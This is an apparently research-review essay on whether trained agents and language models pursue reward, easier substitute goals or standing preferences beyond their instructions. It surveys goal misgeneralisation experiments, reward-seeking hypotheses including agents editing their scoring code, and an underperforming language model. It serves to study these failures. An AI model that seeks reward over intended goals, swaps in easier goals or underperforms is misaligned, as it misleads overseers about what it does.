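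One answer is that training selects agents that earn high reward, and so should produce agents that aim at reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the goal is always the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects as much as for earning reward. Evolution likewise selected for passing on genes, without producing animals that aim to do so. In a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx similarly distinguishes reward as a signal for updating an agent from reward as what the agent tries to achieve.

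Turner's objection counts more against the idea of a reward-seeker than against that of a satisfaction-seeker. Training on thousands of goals repeatedly strengthens computations that compare the input with the world and act to make the world match it, and these computations need not represent the scoring. But a network can learn to do this without valuing the match itself, since an outcome-seeker also has to read its input and compare it with the world.

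Turner also allows that breadth might help reward-seeking. If an agent learns both to solve mazes and to write sonnets, maze skills gain only from mazes, while thoughts about reward could gain from both. *Physics of RL* develops this possibility in a simple mathematical model. In each attempt the agent either reasons about reward or doesn't, so that

expected reward = p · k + (1 − p) · m

where p is the probability that it reasons about reward, k is its average reward when it does, and m is its average reward when it doesn't. Training changes all three, and some of what the agent learns in one environment carries over to others. In one case, reasoning about reward is rare at first but useful, and it carries over well, while other skills hardly carry over at all. It then takes over once the number of environments passes a threshold. The rarer it is at the start, the higher the threshold.

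The model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the division of attempts into just two kinds. The assumption that other skills transfer poorly between tasks is especially doubtful for goal-conditioned agents, because reading the goal input and pursuing what it names is useful in every task. That skill would therefore be a strong competitor to reward-seeking.

Cohen answers Turner with the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to find out early what raises the score and then do more of it. Cohen argues that such an agent is deliberately optimising reward, whatever its deeper motive. The argument is weaker for an agent that is given a goal as input, because it already knows what counts as success and has less need to learn this from the score. Other critics note that a simple learning algorithm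 can produce a network that has learned to plan, and that such a network might plan for reward. Their argument shows that reward-seeking is possible, but not how likely it is.

Turner has become less sceptical about reward-seeking in language models, which are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen thoughts about reward that the models already have. Reward-seeking is therefore more plausible in agents built on language models than in agents that learned only by playing games. Experimenters can also test language models directly for score-seeking.

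### Reward as one hypothesis among several

*What goals will AIs have?* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, lists reward as one of six possible kinds of goal for Agent-3, an imagined language-model agent of about 2027 that automates AI research after reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks. Agent-3 might adopt the goals in its written specification and instructions, the goals its developers intended, or a distorted version of either. It might instead pursue reward, or things that were correlated with reward in training. It could also have some other goal, such as one absorbed from science fiction.

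Their main argument that agents will aim for reward is that an agent with any other aim will sometimes score lower than it could, and training will then push it to focus more on the score. They also give counterarguments, including that conflicts between the other aim and the score may be too rare to matter in a finite training run, and that most humans aren't obsessed with their own reinforcement.

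The reward hypothesis covers two aims. An agent might try to get reinforced, or it might do whatever would earn reinforcement if training were still going on. These aims lead to different behavior once training has ended, or if the agent can edit the code that scores it. After training, an XLand agent with the second aim would keep playing for a high score even though its play was no longer scored.

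None of the six hypotheses exactly describes a satisfaction-seeker. An outcome-seeker resembles an agent that adopts its written instructions, and a reward-seeker fits the reward hypothesis. A satisfaction-seeker also follows written instructions, but it would replace hard ones with easy ones if it could.

Kokotajlo and colleagues also estimated how likely each hypothesis was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. Kokotajlo gave the reward hypothesis 50%, Eli Lifland 20% and Thomas Larsen 5%. They say they are extremely uncertain, but all three gave at least 80% to an "if-else" compromise, in which the agent pursues one goal in some circumstances and a different one in the rest. Such an agent might press the switch in one setting and leave it alone in another, so a single test would not be enough to identify its goals.

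### Why ordinary training cannot settle the matter

Without a switch, the three agents rank the available actions identically in every training situation, so they earn the same rewards. Reward therefore can't lead the learning algorithm to favour one of them, however many episodes it runs. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* makes the more general point that people justify rival predictions about what AI systems will want in the same way, by arguing that the predicted motive would produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. Which motive a network acquires then depends on other things, such as its design, its starting weights and which patterns it learns most easily.

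Adding a switch to training wouldn't reveal what the agent already wanted, because the training would itself teach the agent to press the switch or leave it alone. The lesson would depend on the learning rule. The Q-learning rule used with hindsight relabelling keeps the same goal on both sides of the update:

Q(s, press, A) moves towards r(s′, A) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, A).

Pressing makes A impossible, so its value falls to 0 and the agent learns to leave the switch alone. An engineer who treated the goal as part of the state would let it change along with the rest of the state:

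Q(s, press, A) moves towards r(s′, B) + γ · max Q(s′, a′, B).

Apart from discounting, this value approaches 0.9, and the agent learns to press. The switch and the odds are the same in both cases.

If the switch changed only the goal input and A could still be achieved, the rule that holds A fixed would give pressing a value of about 0.3, the same as not pressing. The rule calculates value as if the agent's later actions will still aim at A, although the agent will be reading B. The agent would then have no reason to seek or avoid a change of goal, apart from the time lost in pressing.

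An informative test would therefore use an agent that had never trained with such a switch. But that agent might press it by accident, or ignore it because it didn't know what the switch did. Experimenters could show the agent what pressing does and then compare two switches, one leading to an easier goal and the other to a goal just as hard as A. An agent that pressed both equally often might be curious or confused. An agent that pressed only the switch to the easier goal would probably be seeking either satisfaction or reward. To find out which, the experimenters could keep rewarding it for achieving A even after the switch had changed the input to B, and see whether an agent that knew this still pressed the switch.

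## The case that training leaves preferences that no instruction supplied

An agent could follow its instructions most of the time and still have preferences that nobody gave it. On this view, training produces neither a neutral tool nor a single aim of satisfying the goal input. It leaves behind many habits and preferences, each specific to the kind of situation in which the agent learned it, and some of them operate whatever the goal input is. The model R(g) + w · R(h), in which an agent pursues the supplied goal g and also a fixed outcome h, can represent this if there are several extra outcomes whose weights depend on the state s:

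R(g) + w₁(s) · R(h₁) + w₂(s) · R(h₂) + …

Most of the weights would be zero most of the time. For example, a robot might favour mugs in kitchens and have no preference elsewhere. Such a preference would be a standing goal only if it made the robot somewhat less successful under every instruction.

### Shards

In 2022 Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, an account of how people come to value things. A shard is an influence on decisions that was formed by past rewards and is active only in certain contexts. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, uses friendship as an example. When someone sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to tell a joke. Similar thoughts then come more readily in similar company. Several shards can be active at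 once, and they compete, each favouring the kinds of plan that brought reward in the past.

The critical review *shard theory is it true for humans* notes that shard theory might also apply to AI, since developers often train AI with reinforcement learning too. In 2023, Daniel Filan interviewed Pope on the podcast AXRP about whether very capable AI will ruthlessly optimise one consistent utility function or have "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

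A goal-conditioned agent could acquire such a shard if it trained on thousands of instructions and nearly all of them required picking something up. Reward would strengthen picking things up under all these instructions, so training would put little pressure on the network to make the habit depend on the goal input. If a user later told the agent to leave everything where it is, the sight of a loose object might still trigger the habit.

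Shard theory is hard to test because the shards it predicts depend on exactly what reinforced a particular brain or network. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) controlled that reinforcement by training 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze. Most agents trained on one object and then on a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had never faced in training, and recorded which one it reached first.

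Each agent's choices largely followed a ranking of the objects. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted through the second, even for colours and shapes that the second stage never rewarded. But these agents had no goal input, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a preference would persist if an agent were explicitly instructed to ignore it. Brown and Young also used only one type of network and one learning algorithm.

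Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where the input could specify some goals but not others. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, and the researchers often couldn't explain why an agent chose a particular goal. They suggest that subtle features of the environment acted as a second, unintended goal input.

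### Capable agents with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues something other than the goal its designers intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. One used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this experiment to explain how AI systems can acquire goals that conflict with their developers' intentions.

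In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were always worth collecting. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. It had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but it also collected keys it didn't need for that.

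The CoinRun agent's two networks learned different substitutes for the coin. One network, the policy, chose actions, and the other, the "critic", estimated how good each situation was. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level, where the coin used to be. But when Langosco and colleagues made that wall passable, the policy moved through it and kept going right in all 114 cases. This fits the idea that training leaves a collection of learned responses better than the idea that it installs one inner goal.

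The CoinRun agent received no instruction, but learned habits can also override a written one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, the expression had exactly two unknowns, and the model asked the user for their values before answering. The prompt also told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values. But when the user asked for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, the model asked, "What's 6?" This habit came from the examples in the prompt, not from reinforcement learning.

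### When a habit outweighs the instruction

Bayes' rule gives a way to separate habit from instruction. For a robot that sees a scene o and receives an instruction l, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, write the probability of an action a as

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The factor P(a | o) is the habit, or how likely the action is in this scene before anyone considers the instruction. The factor P(l | a, o) measures how well the instruction fits the action.

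Suppose a kitchen scene contains a bowl and a mug, and 95% of the training examples there involve reaching for the bowl. A user asks for the mug. If the robot has learned the instruction only weakly, so that it treats "fetch the mug" as four times as good a fit for reaching towards the mug as for reaching towards the bowl, the odds are

mug : bowl = (0.05 × 4) : (0.95 × 1) = 0.20 : 0.95

and the robot reaches for the mug only about 17% of the time. The instruction would have to fit the mug 19 times better just to make the odds even.

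This split applies to any policy, even one that follows every instruction perfectly. For such a policy, the habit P(a | o) only reflects how often people ask for each thing, and the other factor corrects it completely by ruling out reaching for the bowl when someone asks for the mug. A strong habit is therefore a problem only when the robot has learned too little about what the instruction means for its actions.

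Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain why this happens so easily. People often collect robot training data by repeating one task in one scene, so a cabinet in view almost always means that the instruction is to open it. The action can then reveal nothing about the instruction that the scene hasn't already revealed. In the notation of information theory,

I(l; a | o) ≤ H(l | o)

where H(l | o) is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction for someone who can see the scene, and I(l; a | o) is how much of that uncertainty the action removes. With two equally common tasks per scene, the action can carry at most one bit of information about the instruction. With one task per scene, it carries none.

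Lian and colleagues conclude that such data prevents a robot from learning to depend on the instruction. That seems too strong, because a network that used the instruction would fit the data just as well as one that used only the scene. The data favours neither, though recognising a familiar scene may well be easier to learn. The robots in both papers also learned mainly by imitating demonstrations. An agent that learns from reward faces the same problem if the scene gives away its goal, but less so if its designers draw goals independently of the scene.

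### Distant goals reveal little about the next step

Even when goals vary freely, a distant goal may not indicate what to do now. Zhou, Dong and Kao studied this problem in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (October 2026). Their agents learn from recorded behaviour through hindsight relabelling, which labels each action with a later state as its goal.

A label taken from the next moment carries a lot of information about the action, but one taken from much later carries less, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same state. A robot can put three cubes in place in any of six orders and end with the same arrangement, so the final arrangement doesn't show which cube it picked up first, or whether it made a mistake and later corrected it. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the information that a future state carries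 about the current action never increases as that state moves further into the future.

They also prove a limit on how far a policy can depart from habit. Let β be the average behaviour in the data, ignoring goals, and let π* be the policy that a common type of reinforcement learning update aims for. Then

average of D(π*, β)² ≤ (average of Δ²) / 8α² + I(A; G | S)

Here D is a standard distance between two sets of action probabilities, Δ is the gap in estimated value between the best and worst available actions, and α is a constant that sets how strongly value affects the policy. The last term is the information that the goal G carries about the action A once the state S is known. If both terms on the right are small, the policy must stay close to habit.

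Both terms tend to shrink as goals become more distant. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for arriving, wasting a step reduces the discounted return by about 0.009 when the goal is 10 steps away, but by only about 0.00007 when it is 500 steps away. An agent that only imitates doesn't estimate values, so only the information term keeps it from falling back on habit.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by training policies on goals at various distances, then having a perfect planner give them only nearby goals. Policies trained on more distant goals did worse even on these easy ones. The decline was severe for imitation learning and milder for reinforcement learning, where it depended on the training objective. The researchers also measured how much a policy's action changed when they slightly altered the goal or the current state. Training on more distant goals made the action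 less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, whether the goal was near or distant.

The shift appears to cause some of the failures. Zhou and colleagues trained long-horizon policies to copy how a short-horizon policy responded to small changes in the state. Sensitivity to the goal also increased, and success at rearranging three cubes rose from 4% to 30%. Their measure captures only small changes to the input, so a robot that ignores small changes to its goal might still respond when given a completely different arrangement. Low sensitivity to the goal also doesn't show that the policy favours any particular outcome, only that learned habits could have more influence on what it does.

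### What a wrong preference costs in training

A preference that nobody supplied can survive training if it rarely reduces the agent's reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works out when this is possible. In one of its examples, a mouse searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. Running to the corner is a "proxy goal" that works as well as looking for the cheese, except in the few mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

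Standard training tries to maximise average return over a fixed mix of mazes, but in practice it only gets close to the maximum. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 of average return, so if training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible average, it may stop with this mouse. The paper proves more generally that a policy that fully pursues the proxy goal can fall within the tolerance of training when the share of mazes that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal is no larger than that tolerance. The theorem does not show that training will produce such a policy.

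The alternative is to minimise the agent's worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. An adversary looks for the mazes where this gap is largest, and the agent trains on those. The corner-running mouse has high regret when the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum also comes within ε of the best return on any mix of the same mazes. Such a policy can therefore lose at most ε of return to goal misgeneralisation on those mixes.

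They tested both approaches in three grid worlds. In the corner task and a version of the keys and chests game, standard training misgeneralised until about 10% of levels separated the true goal from the proxy. In a third game, with cheese and a dish, about 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. The regret-based methods generally needed fewer levels that separated the two goals, and all of them succeeded in the corner task at 1%. The strongest method, which could edit levels and had access to the best possible score in each, still worked when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

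Less ideal versions sometimes failed. In the keys and chests game, one that estimated the best possible score from the agent's own attempts did worse than standard training. High scores were hard to achieve by chance in levels with few chests, so this version probably underestimated the agent's regret there. The adversary also can't help if it is unable to produce levels that distinguish the intended goal from the one the agent learned, or if the reward is wrong in the levels it finds.

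Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents didn't take a goal as input, but the theorems still apply if the supplied goal is treated as part of the level. A telling level is then a combination of scene and goal in which the extra preference conflicts with the goal. Training a robot on thousands of goals does little to prevent a preference for mugs if almost none of those goals requires leaving a mug alone. Low worst-case regret would limit the preference's effect, since the robot could sacrifice at most ε of its return to pursue mugs under any mix of scenes and goals that the adversary could produce.

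### Incompetence or preference

A sceptic could say that these agents are simply bad at their tasks. Langosco and colleagues themselves say that the CoinRun agent might not recognise the coin when it is somewhere else, and a robot that fetches the bowl may not have understood the word "mug". On this account, the agent falls back on habit when it doesn't know what to do, and calling that habit a preference would be misleading.

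Shah and colleagues set two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. The agent's behaviour in the new situation must be a good way of achieving some other goal, and the agent must be capable of the intended one, meaning that a little further training would be enough for it to do well. They distinguish this from incompetence using an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The agent got stuck when they turned its view upside down, which was incompetence. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent navigated the obstacles skilfully and kept following, although it could see that it was losing reward. Their definition doesn't require the agent to have an inner "desire" to follow the partner.

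Better knowledge should also affect the two kinds of failure differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of how the world works. Improving the model would probably make an incompetent agent more successful, but it could make an agent with the wrong goal better at pursuing it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if two goals call for the same behaviour throughout training, training can produce an agent that understands its world correctly and still pursues the unintended goal when the two call for different behaviour.

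Experimenters can test an agent that takes instructions by removing the object that training rewarded, such as a bowl, and repeating the instruction. If a robot fails to fetch a mug when the bowl is there but succeeds when it isn't, this suggests that the robot understood the request and could carry it out. Fang and colleagues found that robots followed the same instructions better once the object they habitually chose was gone, which suggests that inability explains only part of their failures. But a robot that can't tell which of two objects a word refers to would also do better with only one present. To separate these explanations, experimenters would have to replace the bowl with an equally distracting object that training had never rewarded. If the robot then fetched the mug reliably, its earlier failures would be better evidence of a preference for the bowl.

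The failures of the policies that Zhou and colleagues trained on distant goals look more like incompetence than preference. When one policy failed to move three cubes, its actions were sensitive to all the cubes at once, with no sign that it favoured any. The key-collecting agent is a better candidate for a real preference, because it made detours for keys it didn't need and delayed opening the last chest. But it had only ever had one task, so its behaviour can't show whether it would still collect keys if someone could tell it to do something else.

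## How to tell whether a policy has a standing goal

A goal-conditioned agent allows a better test than the key-collecting agent did, because experimenters can change the goal they supply. For example, a robot in a simulated maze might be able to pursue any of a hundred supplied goals, such as reaching the green door or carrying a cube upstairs. It might also keep touching a yellow ball in the maze, even though none of those goals involves the ball.

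### Four signs in behaviour

If touching the ball is a standing goal, the robot should do it under supplied goals that are unrelated to one another, even when this makes it somewhat worse at achieving them. When something blocks its usual route to the ball, it should find another. It should also go to the ball when its goal input is empty. Each of these behaviors could have another explanation, so each needs its own control experiment.

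Goals that look unrelated may have something in common. If all hundred goals lie at the far end of the corridor that contains the ball, the robot will touch the ball on every trip. Experimenters can control for this by moving the ball and by supplying opposite goals, such as reaching the door and staying away from the door. The ball might still be useful for everything the robot does, in which case the robot touches it only as a means to the supplied goals.

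A behavior that makes the robot worse at its supplied goal is not a harmless habit, but it may just be clumsiness. Running the same maze with a grey cube in place of the ball tests for this. A robot that takes 12 steps where 10 would do in both versions is inefficient. If the extra steps appear only with the ball, and shift location when the ball does, the ball is causing them.

Blocking an agent's usual route tests whether it is pursuing an outcome or repeating a fixed response. The CoinRun agent seemed to show only a fixed response, since it kept running through the end wall once the wall was passable. A robot that opens a door or climbs a ramp to get to the ball is doing more than repeating a movement. But a robot that gives up may still value the ball and not know that another route exists.

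*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows how much an agent's beliefs can distort the results of such a test. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows that treatment 0 succeeds for 40% of its usual patients and treatment 1 for 60%. Its users then want it to treat people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two different models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under the first, treatment 0 would succeed for 20% of these new patients and treatment 1 for 80%. Under the second, treatment 0 would succeed for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. Two AIs with the same goal and the same record could therefore make opposite choices if they believed different models.

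Experimenters can partly get around this problem with goal-conditioned agents by supplying "touch the yellow ball" as a goal. If the robot then takes the new route, it knows the route and can use it, so ignorance is a poor explanation for never taking it under other goals.

When the goal input is empty, no supplied goal competes with touching the ball, so even a weak interest in the ball should be enough to make the agent go to it. But many agents never receive an empty input in training. If goals are positions on a map, an input of all zeros may be processed as the position (0, 0), and a network that has learned to stay still until it receives a goal may do nothing. Going to the ball by default therefore supports other evidence of a standing goal, but it is neither sufficient nor necessary for one.

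### The price of a detour

The formal version of the question treats the robot as though it maximised the discounted sum of

r(s) = r_g(s) + r₀(s)

where r_g is the reward for the supplied goal g and r₀ is a reward that stays the same whatever g is. This is the earlier model R(g) + w · R(h), with the weight absorbed into r₀ and room for more than one outcome. The robot has a standing goal if r₀ differs from zero in a way that affects what it does.

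Suppose that arriving at the supplied goal is worth 1, discounted by 0.95 a step, and that the shortest route takes 10 steps. The robot takes 12 steps instead, touching the yellow ball on the way. The two routes are worth

0.95¹⁰ = 0.5987 and 0.95¹² = 0.5404

so the robot has given up about 0.058. If it made this choice knowingly, the ball is worth at least 0.058 to it, measured from the start of the trip. If it touches the ball on the sixth step, the reward at that moment must be at least 0.058 / 0.95⁶, or about 0.079, because discounting applies to the ball too.

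Longer detours can set an upper limit on the ball's value. A four-step detour lowers the value of arrival by 0.111, to 0.4877. If the robot makes two-step detours but refuses four-step ones, the ball is worth between 0.058 and 0.111.

The same two extra steps reveal very little when the goal is far away. At 100 steps, they reduce the robot's discounted return by only about 0.0006, so almost any interest in the ball, or almost any small error in the robot's estimates, would be enough to produce them. Tests should therefore use nearby goals. The figures also assume that the robot discounts future reward at the rate used in training. If it didn't discount at all and had no deadline, the detour wouldn't reduce its return.

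### Why behaviour cannot fix the extra reward completely

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, but it can't uniquely identify r₀ from behaviour alone because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of a reward function that assigns the same reward to every action in every state. All behaviour is optimal under that function, including whatever the agent did. Multiplying all rewards by ten also leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged.

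A less obvious ambiguity comes from "potential shaping". Give each state s a number Φ(s), and change the reward for moving from s to s′ to

r′(s, s′) = r(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose Φ is 0.1 inside a certain corridor and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.95. The robot gains 0.095 on entering the corridor, loses 0.005 for each further step inside, and loses 0.1 on leaving. After discounting, these amounts cancel exactly, however long the robot stays. The extra reward is nonzero and the same for every supplied goal, but it never gives the robot a reason to do anything differently.

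Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, identified which changes to a reward function leave various kinds of behaviour the same, and showed that some ambiguity remains even with unlimited data. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless if every candidate function leads to the same result in the intended use, but it can cause problems when the use changes. For example, a reward function can assign any value to events that are impossible in the current environment, and those values matter once the events become possible. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour determines the rewards only up to potential shaping and changes to cases the agent never visits.

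Goal-conditioned agents introduce a further ambiguity because their behaviour depends only on the sum r_g + r₀. An observer could remove r₀ and add it to every r_g without changing the predicted behaviour. The robot would then be described as having no standing goal, but each of its hundred instructions would include an extra preference, such as "reach the green door, preferably by way of the ball". To rule out this description, the observer has to fix each r_g in advance, most naturally by using the rewards from training.

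Once that decision is made, varying the tasks can reveal a standing reward. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a person whose reward in each task is R + θ, where R is the known reward for that task and θ is a fixed, unknown reward that the person brings to every task. For a driver, R might cover parallel parking and θ might cover courtesy to pedestrians. This is the same model as r_g + r₀. No single task can identify θ, but an experimenter who chooses the tasks can find it by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. In each state, the person may either stay or move to a reference state worth 0. Staying shows that R + θ is at least 0 there, and leaving shows that it is at most 0. The experimenter then adjusts R and tries again. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01 in every state, because each task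 tests all the states at once.

Amin and colleagues also prove that two versions of θ lead to the same behaviour across all possible tasks only if they differ by a constant, so the yellow ball would stand out clearly. But their method requires setting R precisely, and a goal input usually specifies which outcome to pursue but not how much it is worth. The experimenter can change the length of the detour instead, and Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complicated proof works when only the environment can be altered.

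If the environment is fixed and only the task reward varies, some of θ may be impossible to infer. For example, if the robot would spend the same amount of time beside the ball under every policy available to it, no choice of goals can reveal whether it likes being there.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives another way to recover the reward of an agent whose choices are random in a known way. Observing the agent act on the same reward under two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines that reward up to a constant. Current methods still need assumptions of this kind. For example, *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies each task's reward by assuming that it satisfies a known normalising equation.

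All these results also assume that the agent chooses well by its own standards or makes errors of a known kind. A trained network doesn't reliably do either. Its detour to the ball might come from a reward for the ball or from a bad estimate of the distance, and a method that assumes good planning will attribute the detour to the reward.

### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Other researchers measure how strongly an agent pursues a goal, instead of trying to recover its exact reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which treats behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming the agent is optimising a given utility function.

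To get predictions from U, they use policies that reach a given level of expected utility while otherwise being as random as possible. For a single decision d in situation x, these policies have the form

π_β(d | x) ∝ exp(β · expected utility of d in x)

where a higher β means a more reliable optimiser. The score is the improvement over random guessing, using whichever β predicts the agent best:

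MEG = max over β of the average of [log π_β(d | x) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions. With several decisions, the terms are added up.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model predicts the mouse's choices with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG measures how well U predicts behaviour, whether the mouse seeks high U or low U.

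MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small grid where an agent tries to reach a corner without falling off a cliff. The agent scored lower the more randomly it acted. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for the actual reward also fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of trying. But the score stayed high when they had a neural network search for the utility function that best predicted the agent's actions, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares and so looked like it wanted only those.

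This kind of search could find a standing goal, but the result depends on which variables the utility function may use. If it may use the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because Shah's trick utility function is then allowed. For agents that take instructions, MacDermott and colleagues say that the variables must include the instruction. Suppose a robot is told "left" or "right" equally often and always obeys. With a utility function over only its final position, the robot scores 0, because the function doesn't help predict its moves. Adding the instruction to the function makes every move predictable and raises the score to 0.69.

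Leaving the instruction out is a useful test for r₀ only if the instructions are balanced. A robot that always obeys "right" but obeys "left" only 60% of the time ends up on the right in 70% of runs if it gets each instruction equally often. Its score for position alone is then 0.08. A perfectly obedient robot gets the same score if 70% of its instructions are "right". Even with balanced instructions, the test can't tell a preference for the right from a tendency to mishear "left".

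MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge other limits of MEG. If the yellow ball isn't included among the variables, the score won't show whether the agent pursues it. Two almost identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice takes them to different parts of the environment. They also prove that an agent that can affect an end only through an intermediate variable scores at least as high for that variable as for the end, so MEG can't distinguish ends from means.

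### Comparing performance with ability

A low score for pursuing a goal may only mean that the agent is bad at it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing an agent's return with what its abilities would allow:

GD = (actual return − random return) / (return with full use of ability − random return)

A score of 1 means the agent does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

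One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful model measures every block repeatedly. The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured equally well during the tower task. A tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 16.8 cm and the model's actual towers averaged 16.2 cm, its score would be (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or 0.67.

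They tested eight language models in spring 2025, and most scored below 1 on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Except for the Gemini models, the order was also similar in a persistence test, where a tower collapsed partway through and the model could rebuild it or give up.

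Everitt and colleagues note that these scores measure only how an agent pursues the goal in the prompt. They suggest that a shortfall might come from background goals, such as a trained tendency to keep answers short or finish promptly, much as animals balance their aims against saving energy. A low score is compatible with a standing goal but doesn't identify one. A score of 1 is more informative, because an agent that fully uses its ability on a task isn't holding any back for another aim. This holds only if any standing goal was inactive when the researchers measured the agent's ability. If yellow blocks distracted a robot both in the small task used to measure its ability and in the large one, the researchers would underestimate its ability, and the distraction wouldn't lower its score.

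Persistence alone can't settle whether a policy has a standing goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test protocol, FIT-Eval, whose scale for "purpose" rises from systems that represent no goal to ones that keep their goals despite distractions. An agent that kept pursuing each supplied goal despite distractions could score well on this scale without having any goal of its own.

### Comparing one command with another

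Modirshanechi and colleagues, who distinguished three meanings of reaching a goal, also define a measure called goal sensitivity. Let J(g, π_g′) be the agent's return when reward depends on goal g but its input names g′. Goal sensitivity is

C = average of J(g, π_g) − average of J(g, π_g′)

where g and g′ are independent random goals in the second average. It is the gain from telling the agent the right goal instead of a random one, and it is 0 for an agent that ignores its input.

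A high C shows that the input affects what an agent does, but it doesn't rule out other influences. Suppose a maze has four rooms and the goal is to be in a named room at a fixed time. Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that in this case C equals the average success rate minus 1/n, where n is the number of possible goals. Agent A fails on 10% of trips and ends up in one of the other rooms at random. When Agent B fails, it always ends up in the room with the yellow ball.

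| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success when sent to the ball's room | 90% | 100% |
| Success when sent to another room | 90% | 86.7% |
| Ends in the ball's room when sent elsewhere | 3.3% | 13.3% |
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Goal sensitivity | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Only the third row shows any sign of a standing goal, and averaging removes that sign. Agent B even meets the paper's condition for a "consistent" policy, since it achieves each goal at least as well when aiming for it as when aiming for another. An experimenter looking for r₀ would have to keep the full record of where the agent went under each command, including failed trips.

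### Looking inside the agent as well

The closest published experiment to the yellow ball used a key as the distraction. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through text mazes to a goal square. When there was a locked door on the route, the model fetched the key and got through every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it nearer to the key.

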